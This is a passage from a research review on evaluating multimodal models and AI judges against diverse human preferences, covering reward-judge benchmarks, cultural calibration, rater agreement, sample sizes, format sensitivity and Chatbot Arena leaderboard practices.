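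UnifiedReward-7B changed its verdict on only 16.5% of the open-ended items with a conflict, compared with 36.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from. Training on overall preferences seems to have taught it to pick the same winner whatever the question. R1-Reward, another judge built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changed its verdict on 45.6%, so training a judge doesn't always have this effect.

The proprietary judges GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may also have scored lower than they would on a neutral selection of pairs. Before any person saw the pairs, the team discarded those on which all three models preferred the same answer, leaving only pairs on which they disagreed.

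The nine annotators were all doctoral students in computer science. They first discussed 20 practice examples until they agreed on how to apply the criteria. Three of them then labelled each pair, and a label was kept only if all three chose the same answer, or if two did and the third declared a tie. Multi-Crit therefore tests whether a judge can apply many criteria, but not whether its judgments match the preferences of different kinds of people. For example, it does not show whether older and younger readers would agree on which answer is more expressive.

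### Criteria in the rater's own words

In Omni-RewardBench, the benchmark from *Omni-Reward*, annotators write each item's criterion in free text. Its 3,725 items cover nine tasks: answering questions about text, images, video or sound; generating images, video, sound or 3D objects; and editing images. For 3D objects, the judge receives pictures from several angles.

With ties allowed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 66.5%, compared with 64.6% for GPT-4o. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. But Claude's average excludes the two audio tasks, which it didn't attempt. On the seven tasks both judges completed, GPT-4o averaged 67.8%. Without ties, Claude led on those tasks by 76.7% to 76.3%.

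The judges did much worse outside text. They averaged 67.3% on text answers, 55.3% on generated images and 48.6% on edited images. On generated sound, six general models averaged 34.8%, about the same as guessing. *Omni-Reward* also trained a reward model, which scored 64.0% on sound. Its training data included 69,000 pairs with written criteria that GPT-4o had generated. A version trained without those pairs scored 58.7% across all nine tasks, compared with 65.4% for the full model, so judges seem to need training in following written criteria as well as general preference data.

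Free-text criteria could help a benchmark represent people whom a fixed list overlooks. For example, a rater could write "the older relatives should have the best seats", and the judge would compare two wedding pictures by that criterion. But the raters here were three doctoral students in computer science. They discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, then another 15% because their preferences conflicted. The high scores on text therefore show that a judge can apply a criterion when three similar people agree on what it means.

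*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) also criticises the benchmark's short answers, which average only 133 tokens (short pieces of text), while current video models often reason at length before answering. Its other criticism is that each judge gives only one verdict per pair, so a preference for whichever answer comes first can change the score. Multimodal RewardBench 2 avoids this problem by presenting every pair in both orders.

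*Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate benchmark with the same name and tests more than 20 judges on material that combines text, sound and images. Some judges misperceived the material, and others relied on one medium and neglected the rest.

#### Agreement falls outside text

In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used both people and AI models such as GPT-4o to label preferences. To check the labels, they had ten annotators compare 100 pairs from each of eight tasks. Agreement was 73.2% for text answers, 63.2% for generated images, 60.8% for video and 58.7% for sound.

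Ji and colleagues describe these figures both as agreement between people and AI and as agreement among people. Part of the drop in agreement may come from people disagreeing more about pictures and sounds than about text. Either way, a designer can't assume that a judge tested on text will work as well on images. When the labels came with a written critique and suggestions for improvement, agreement rose by 6.0 points for generated images but only 0.9 for text. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their 45 annotators weren't diverse enough to represent people's preferences generally.

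### Correcting a judge's cultural blind spots

CulturalFrames showed that automatic metrics agree poorly with local viewers. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, tried to close this gap by training a reward model on those viewers' ratings. They started with Phi-3.5-vision, a small vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters, and made three changes:

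1. They added a fixed instruction to every prompt. It directs the model to look beyond the stated objects to family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals, and to penalise stereotypes.
2. They connected the last stage of the model to its early record of the image. Small details such as utensils or ritual objects can fade as a model processes a picture, and this connection lets the final score draw on them directly.
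3. They replaced written answers with a single number and trained the model on pairs of pictures for the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

The model scored the preferred picture of "children playing traditional taiko drums at a Japanese summer festival" at 1.14 and the rejected one at 0.44. A rater had complained that the sticks in the rejected picture didn't hit the drums.

The model picked the higher-rated picture in 83.5% of test pairs. VQAScore, which checks whether a picture matches its prompt, did so in 76.8%, GPT-4o in 72.5%, and PickScore, a reward model trained on the votes in Pick-a-Pic, in 68.0%. With about 500 test pairs, the best score has a margin of error of about three points, so the lead over VQAScore is probably real.

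The comparison still favours the new model, because only that model had trained on ratings from the same project. Chang and Chen had also removed about 9% of the pairs because the two pictures' ratings were close, and they acknowledge that this may partly explain the gap.

The instruction appears to help most, since accuracy fell to 74.7% without it. But the team removed it only at test time, from a model trained with it, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format. Removing the connection to the early record of the image lowered accuracy to 81.1%, but a drop this small could be partly due to chance.

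#### Would it work for another country?

Chang and Chen report no test on countries left out of training. The data covers the ten countries in CulturalFrames, and the model trained on 70% of the pairs. A high score may therefore mean that the model has learned what raters in Japan or Brazil complain about, not that it can recognise a mistake in a picture of Kenya. The fixed instruction names no country's customs, so it can't supply the missing knowledge. For a new country, the judge would have to rely on what Phi-3.5-vision already knew, and Chang and Chen expect that to limit its judgments of rare objects and practices.

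Researchers could easily run the missing test by training the model on nine countries, testing it on the tenth, and repeating this for each country. They would also need to compare each result with GPT-4o's accuracy on the same country, since some countries' pairs may be easier to judge. If accuracy fell to the level of a general judge, developers would need local ratings from every country they wanted to cover.

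### Calibrating a judge for each group

AI judges can most safely replace human raters on questions where people agree, such as whether a description mentions an object that isn't in the photograph. For questions of taste, designers need evidence that a judge's ratings match those of the people the benchmark claims to represent. Telling a judge to answer as a member of a group isn't enough, since DIVE's AI raters, prompted this way, matched people poorly.

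Designers can remove some errors before they ask anyone to vote by showing the judge each pair in both orders and checking whether it favours long answers. They should also look for biases specific to multimodal outputs. On the reasoning task in Multimodal RewardBench 2, judges were 28 to 49 points more accurate when the annotators' preferred answer contained an image than when it was text alone. This suggests that the judges favour answers with images.

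The next step is to collect votes from each group on a sample of the benchmark's own pairs, including pairs on which people disagree. For a judge that gives numbers, designers can then fit one extra value per group:

P(group g prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b_g × d))

Here *d* is the judge's score for A minus its score for B, and *b* shows how well that difference predicts the group's votes. If the judge scores picture A one point higher than B and *b* is 0.8 for younger raters, about 69% of them should prefer A. If *b* is 0 for older raters, the judge's scores don't predict their choices, and if it is negative, they tend to prefer the picture with the lower score. The formula can rescale or reverse the judge's scores, but it can't account for details those scores don't reflect, such as who sits at the head of the table.

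If a judge only names winners, designers can correct a model's win rate using a sample of human votes. Suppose a judge compares a model with its rivals on 10,000 pairs and picks the model in 62% of them. Older raters also vote on 200 of those pairs. In this sample, the judge picks the model 60% of the time, but the raters pick it 51% of the time. Subtracting the nine-point difference from 62% gives an estimated win rate of 53% among older people.

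In this simple form, the correction saves human effort only when the judge agrees with the group's votes on more than about 75% of individual pairs. The 200 human votes alone give a margin of error of about seven points. If the judge and the raters disagree on 30% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a margin of about eight points, which is no improvement. If they disagree on only 10%, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 500 human votes. Gemini 3 Pro was close to the 75% level on Multimodal RewardBench 2, but only after the team had removed the disputed pairs.

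A small sample might also be used to change the judge itself. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that uses up to 130 labelled examples to adjust a model's internal activity without retraining it. With LLaVA-OneVision-7B as the judge, overall accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench rose from 48.0% to 53.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from safety, where accuracy rose from 4.9% to 81.6%. Accuracy on general preferences fell from 51.8% to 48.6%, and with Qwen2.5-VL-7B it rose by only one point. The method may be good at teaching a judge a clear rule, but these results give little reason to expect that it could teach a judge a group's taste.

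Designers should test a calibrated judge on votes they didn't use for calibration, checking separately for each group and for pairs on which people disagree. They can usefully compare the judge's predictions with those of another member of the same group. For example, if one older rater predicts other older raters' choices better than the judge does, designers should keep collecting votes from older people. They should also repeat the test when they add models, because a judge that matched a group's votes on last year's pictures may not match them on pictures with new strengths and faults.

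## Checking that the scores are reliable and valid

Calibrating a judge against human votes helps only if the votes are sound. A score is reliable if repeating the test would give much the same result, and valid if it measures what its designers meant it to.

### What low agreement means

Krippendorff's alpha compares raters' disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

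For pairwise votes, D_o is how often two raters of the same item choose different outputs. D_e is how often two votes picked at random from all the items would differ. For ratings, the formula can treat a three-point gap as a larger disagreement than a one-point gap.

Suppose ten raters compare many pairs of wedding pictures, and the left and right pictures win equally often overall, so D_e is about 0.5. If every item splits nine to one, 9 of the 45 pairs of raters disagree on each item, so D_o is 0.2 and alpha is 0.6. If every item splits six to four, 24 of the 45 pairs of raters disagree, and alpha is about −0.07. A benchmark full of items like the wedding dinner would have an alpha near zero even if every rater chose with care.

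Alpha can also be low because one answer dominates. If raters call 90% of pictures harmless, two labels picked at random would differ only 18% of the time. Raters who agree 85% of the time would then get an alpha of just 0.17. A checklist for evaluators, *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), suggests also reporting plain percentage agreement, to show whether the correction for chance is making alpha low.

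The low agreement in DIVE (0.24) and CulturalFrames (0.32 for matching the prompt) could therefore come from careless raters, an unclear question or real differences between people. Designers can start to separate these causes by showing raters some items twice, with the pictures swapped the second time. A rater who guesses on one item in five would repeat only about 82% of their choices. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) describes a similar check on text conversations. Nineteen raters judged some items in two phases, and the researchers counted how often each rater contradicted an earlier answer.

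If raters mostly repeat their choices, designers can then compare agreement within groups and between them.

| Likely cause | Same rater, second time | Agreement within groups | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often changes | Low | Attention checks |
| Unclear question | Mostly repeats, if each rater sticks to one reading | Low | Written reasons, clearer wording |
| Difference between groups | Mostly repeats | Higher than between groups | New raters from the same groups |
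| Personal taste | Mostly repeats | No higher than between groups | More votes from each person |

The first two tests can't distinguish disagreement caused by an unclear question from disagreement caused by personal taste. If designers ask which wedding picture is "more appropriate", some raters may choose the one that fits the prompt and others the more respectful one. Designers could ask half of the raters a clearer question. If agreement is higher in that half, the original wording caused at least part of the disagreement.

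Removing raters who often disagree with the majority would be a mistake, because it would also remove people with minority tastes. Repeating items avoids this problem by comparing each person's ratings with their own earlier ones. Rastogi and colleagues used attention checks, and DIVE's public data includes the ratings of people who failed them, so other researchers can test whether excluding those ratings changes the results.

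### How many raters, and at what cost

For a win rate near 50%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

where *n* is the number of independent votes. About 96 votes give a margin of 10 percentage points, and about 384 give 5. With 30 groups like DIVE's, that makes 2,880 or 11,520 votes. DIVE paid $22.50 for about 50 judgements, or 45 cents each, so the votes would cost about $1,300 or $5,200.

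Those prices assume that every vote comes from a different person, but few people would read instructions and give consent for 45 cents. Raters usually judge many items, and one person's votes tend to resemble each other. Someone who dislikes formal dinners will vote against them again and again. Survey statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

effective votes = total votes / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

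Here *m* is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person. If ρ is 0.1 and each person votes 50 times, 5.9 votes are worth one independent vote.

| Margin in each of 30 groups | One vote per person | 50 votes per person, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2,880 people, $1,296 | 360 people, $8,100 |
| 5 points | 11,520 people, $5,184 | 1,380 people, $31,050 |

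These figures exclude platform fees, repeated items and replacements for careless raters. DIVE had about 24 people per group, so each group cast about 1,200 votes. If ρ were 0.1 for a pairwise version, those votes would give only as much information as about 203 independent votes. The margin of error would then be 7 points, instead of the 3 points calculated by treating all the votes as independent. Asking the same 24 people to judge more pictures would hardly help, because their votes could never give more information than 240 independent votes.

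Results for individual items cost far more. To estimate how each of 30 groups splits on each of 1,000 items to within 10 percentage points, designers would need 2.88 million votes, which would cost about $1.3 million at DIVE's rate. They could instead estimate overall win rates for every group and study a few disputed items in detail.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when researchers ignore who gave each rating. They used text datasets to simulate one model that answered like the human raters and another with 30% of its answers changed at random. They calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. With 5,000 ratings of chatbot conversations, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when they kept track of raters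 and 0.019 when they didn't, so ignoring the raters made the evidence look stronger than it was. In another dataset, the same people rated comments in batches of 20. Accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures.

#### Detecting a small preference

Even independent votes may be too few to detect a real preference. If 60% of a group prefers model X, a sample of 96 people has only about a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant lead. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for a 90% chance:

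n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

where δ is the distance from an even split. A 60% preference requires 263 votes, and a 56% preference requires 731. In the Pick-a-Pic data, 14.2% of comparisons were within 10 points of even. Lee points out that an inconclusive result in such cases doesn't show that two models are equally good, only that there may have been too few votes to tell them apart.

Lee recommends estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. But a pilot of 50 votes has a margin of error of 14 points, so a result of 56% could reflect a true preference anywhere from 42% to 70%. The number of votes calculated from the pilot is therefore only a rough guide.

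Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. With 30 groups, there are 435 pairs to compare, and about 22 would look significant at the 5% level even if no groups differed. Designers can reduce this risk by choosing a few comparisons in advance and confirming surprising results with new raters.

#### More raters or more items?

With a fixed budget, designers must choose between many items with few raters each and fewer items with many raters. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends more items if the aim is to match the majority's answer, and more raters per item, often more than ten, if the aim is to capture the range of opinion. This advice draws on simulations in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). In every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough to tell two models apart on at least one measure.

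The total number of ratings needed depends on how different the models are. In the 2026 simulations by Pandita and colleagues, when only 20% of the second model's answers changed, a measure of the spread of answers needed 2,500 ratings of chatbot conversations, with 100 raters per item, to tell the models apart. Majority-vote accuracy couldn't reliably separate them even with 50,000 ratings.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise found that up to 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible. But *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for translation, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

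The translation study compared only one and two ratings per item, and its goal was to rank systems rather than describe how people disagreed. The case for more raters is stronger for a benchmark of diverse preferences. In the 2023 study of conversations, about a quarter of items had nearly equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes, with 15 to 25 on each side. Three raters drawn from an evenly split population would all agree a quarter of the time, which would hide the split. But a benchmark also needs enough items, because results from only 25 wedding scenes might reflect those scenes more than weddings in general. Designers could collect a few votes on every item and many on a random subset.

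### Comparing groups across languages and cultures

Having enough votes won't help if groups understand the question differently. An English question about which wedding picture is more "appropriate" may become one about politeness in another language. Researchers usually have two people translate a question independently, then compare the translations. They may also have a third person translate it back into English, though a literal but awkward translation can pass that test. Asking people in interviews to explain the question in their own words catches more of these problems. Researchers can also randomly assign bilingual people to see one version or the other. If the two groups' answers differ, the wording is a likely cause, because the groups should otherwise be alike.

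Rating habits can also create false differences between groups. People in some cultures use the ends of a scale more often, while others stay near the middle or tend to agree with any statement. Suppose raters in one country give picture A a 5 and picture B a 4, and raters in another give them a 4 and a 3. Both groups prefer A by one point. The second group may like both pictures less, or may rate more strictly.

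To find out, survey researchers test for measurement invariance, which means that a question works the same way in each group. They ask several questions about the same opinion and fit a formula such as

rating = τ + λ × opinion

The constant τ is a group's expected rating when the opinion is at zero, and λ is how much the rating rises as the opinion gets stronger. Researchers first check that the same questions belong together in each group, then that λ is the same across groups, then that τ is. If λ is the same but τ isn't, they can compare how opinions vary within each group but not the groups' average ratings.

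Designers could also have everyone rate a few reference pictures with obvious faults, such as guests with six fingers. If raters in the second country score these one point lower as well, they are probably stricter. This works only if both groups see the faults the same way, so pictures with technical faults make better references than pictures with cultural ones.

Pairwise votes avoid many of these problems because each rater compares two pictures by the same personal standard, but they don't show whether a group dislikes both. Adjusting each person's ratings to the same average has the same drawback because it removes real dissatisfaction along with differences in rating habits.

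### Does the result survive a change of format?

Models' answers can also change with the wording or layout of a question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five text models on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. The models, all since superseded, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often shifted the models' responses by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers who use only one format could therefore mistake an effect of layout for a cultural leaning.

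The models also judged cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Their preferences changed when they had to give reasons first, and when they judged as a hiring manager, job applicant or career coach. Some of these changes are reasonable, because an applicant and an employer may want different things from a letter.

Khan and colleagues then asked the models to answer as people from particular countries. With a standard prompt, the distance between models and people was 6.14 times the distance between people from different countries. An optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing a model's individual choices with national averages, which are closer together than individual choices are.

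Adding a neutral option can change the preferences a test measures. An earlier study found that GPT-4o valued lives differently by nationality when it had to choose between countries. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern with a four-point scale, but when they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The unequal values may have come from forcing a choice, though a model that chooses a neutral answer can still have a leaning that affects its other decisions.

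Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited set of cases, and they don't conclude that cultural evaluations are fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and look for changes that would overturn their results.

Multimodal tests can have similar problems. For example, VisionValueBench's scores for uncertainty avoidance were unstable. Designers could run a sample of items in several reasonable formats and publish the range of scores. If swapping two pictures changes a model's win rate by eight points, a five-point lead is weak evidence that it is better than another model.

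### Does the score predict preferences?

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving some benchmark questions more weight could make a score predict preferences better. Each text model's score is a weighted sum of its results on the questions, much like the sum PAT uses for pictures. The method learns the weights from pairs of models, using the kind of loss used to train reward models, so that the preferred model in each pair tends to score higher.

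The team started with results for 4,576 models and used 21,065 questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and reasoning. Reward models, rather than people, supplied the preferences by scoring the language models' answers to a separate set of prompts. The team learned the weights from smaller models and tested those weights on models with at least 30 billion parameters. The table shows how often the benchmark put two of these larger models in the same order as a reward model for helpfulness, which guessing would do half the time.

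| Benchmark score | ArmoRM's preferences | GPT2 reward model's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| All questions equal | 60.5% | 47.7% |
| Best single task | 67.8% | 60.6% |
| Reweighted questions | 76.5% | 63.7% |

Choosing the most relevant task accounted for nearly half of the improvement for ArmoRM and most of it for GPT2. Both reward models were meant to represent helpfulness, yet the same questions predicted one much better than the other. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the method needs a benchmark already related to the target preference. Mathematics questions, for example, are unlikely to show who wants wedding guests to sit on the floor, however they are weighted.

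A single set of weights also gives every group the same ranking of models. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of items on detail and brevity. Model X scores 0.9 on detail and 0.5 on brevity, while model Y scores 0.6 and 0.9. X leads by 0.82 to 0.66 for a group that gives detail 80% of the weight, but Y leads by 0.84 to 0.58 for a group that gives brevity 80%. Weighting both equally puts Y ahead by 0.75 to 0.70, which would mislead the first group. Designers could learn separate weights for each group, but Gutierrez and colleagues didn't test this. They also acknowledge that reward models may not capture how varied human preferences are.

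The data requirements would also be a problem. The method needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. Some sets of as few as 20 models were enough, but the team found them by trying many sets and seeing which worked best. A multimodal benchmark with votes on 30 models wouldn't have enough models to select from in this way. Its designers could more easily check validity by comparing its scores with new votes from each group, on models and items they hadn't used to build it.

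### Private testing and training for the leaderboard

Developers can raise a model's score without making it better for most users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about 2 million Chatbot Arena battles and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the vision leaderboard. Developers could publish the result for one variant and keep the others private.

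Choosing the best of many results raises a score through luck alone. If 27 identical models are scored with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of the vision-language model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

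Arena replied that the copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer who picks the highest score benefits from that noise. Arena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. It also objected that the larger gains in Singh and colleagues' simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. Singh and colleagues' paper reports those gains inconsistently, with about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text.

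New votes remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of choosing the variant that best suits Arena's voters. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059. Arena considers it useful to help developers find their best model, but the variant its voters like best may not suit anyone else, which matters for a benchmark of diverse preferences. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Arena's statement that Meta should have made clear that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick entry was customised for human preference. He also criticised Arena's first response to the paper for not addressing the incentive to test many models and publish only the best.

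#### What access to arena data adds

Developers can also train on the site's conversations. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data from Arena. On ArenaHard, a text benchmark of 500 Arena prompts, their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. Singh and colleagues report a 112% gain, which is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

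Arena points out in its reply that an AI judge scored ArenaHard without any human votes. The experiment therefore shows that arena data improves GPT-4o's scores on Arena-style prompts, but not how many points a developer would gain on the leaderboard. Some gain on the leaderboard is plausible because prompts recur. In a sample of prompts Arena sent to Cohere, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

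Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard.

#### Later rule changes

Arena now marks a score as preliminary if the votes came from private testing, until the model has enough votes from after its release. It originally planned to do this only when more than ten variants were tested in parallel. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) added a check for models that appear on the site before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the pre-release and public versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

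Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every result and setting a strict limit on private variants, such as three at a time. A later version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several private variants and withdraw them. Arena also still shares conversations from private tests with the developers.

### Hidden items and new raters

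Keeping some items secret makes it harder to train on the test. Designers can publish a sample of the items so that others can check their quality, then compare each model's win rate on public and hidden items of the same kind. A much higher win rate on the public items would suggest that the model's developer had trained on them. With 384 independent votes on each set, a gap of less than about 7 points could be due to chance.

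When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it receives every test prompt, so hidden items don't stay hidden for long. Benchmark designers can avoid this by running open-weight models themselves, but for other models they should replace items after use. They should also limit how many variants each developer can submit, because a developer who submits 27 can benefit from luck even when the items are hidden.

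The raters also need to be replaced periodically. Regular raters may learn to recognise a model's style, and developers who see enough results could tune a model to a small panel's taste. But if designers replace all the raters at once, they can't tell whether a score changed because of the models or the raters. They could replace a third of each group at a time, using the same recruitment rules, and have old and new raters judge some of the same outputs.

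Older models need retesting for the same reason. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, removing one of four models halfway through, while the mix of prompts was changing, altered the final ranking of the others. Designers who change their items or raters could keep a few older models in every round to link each new set of votes to the last.
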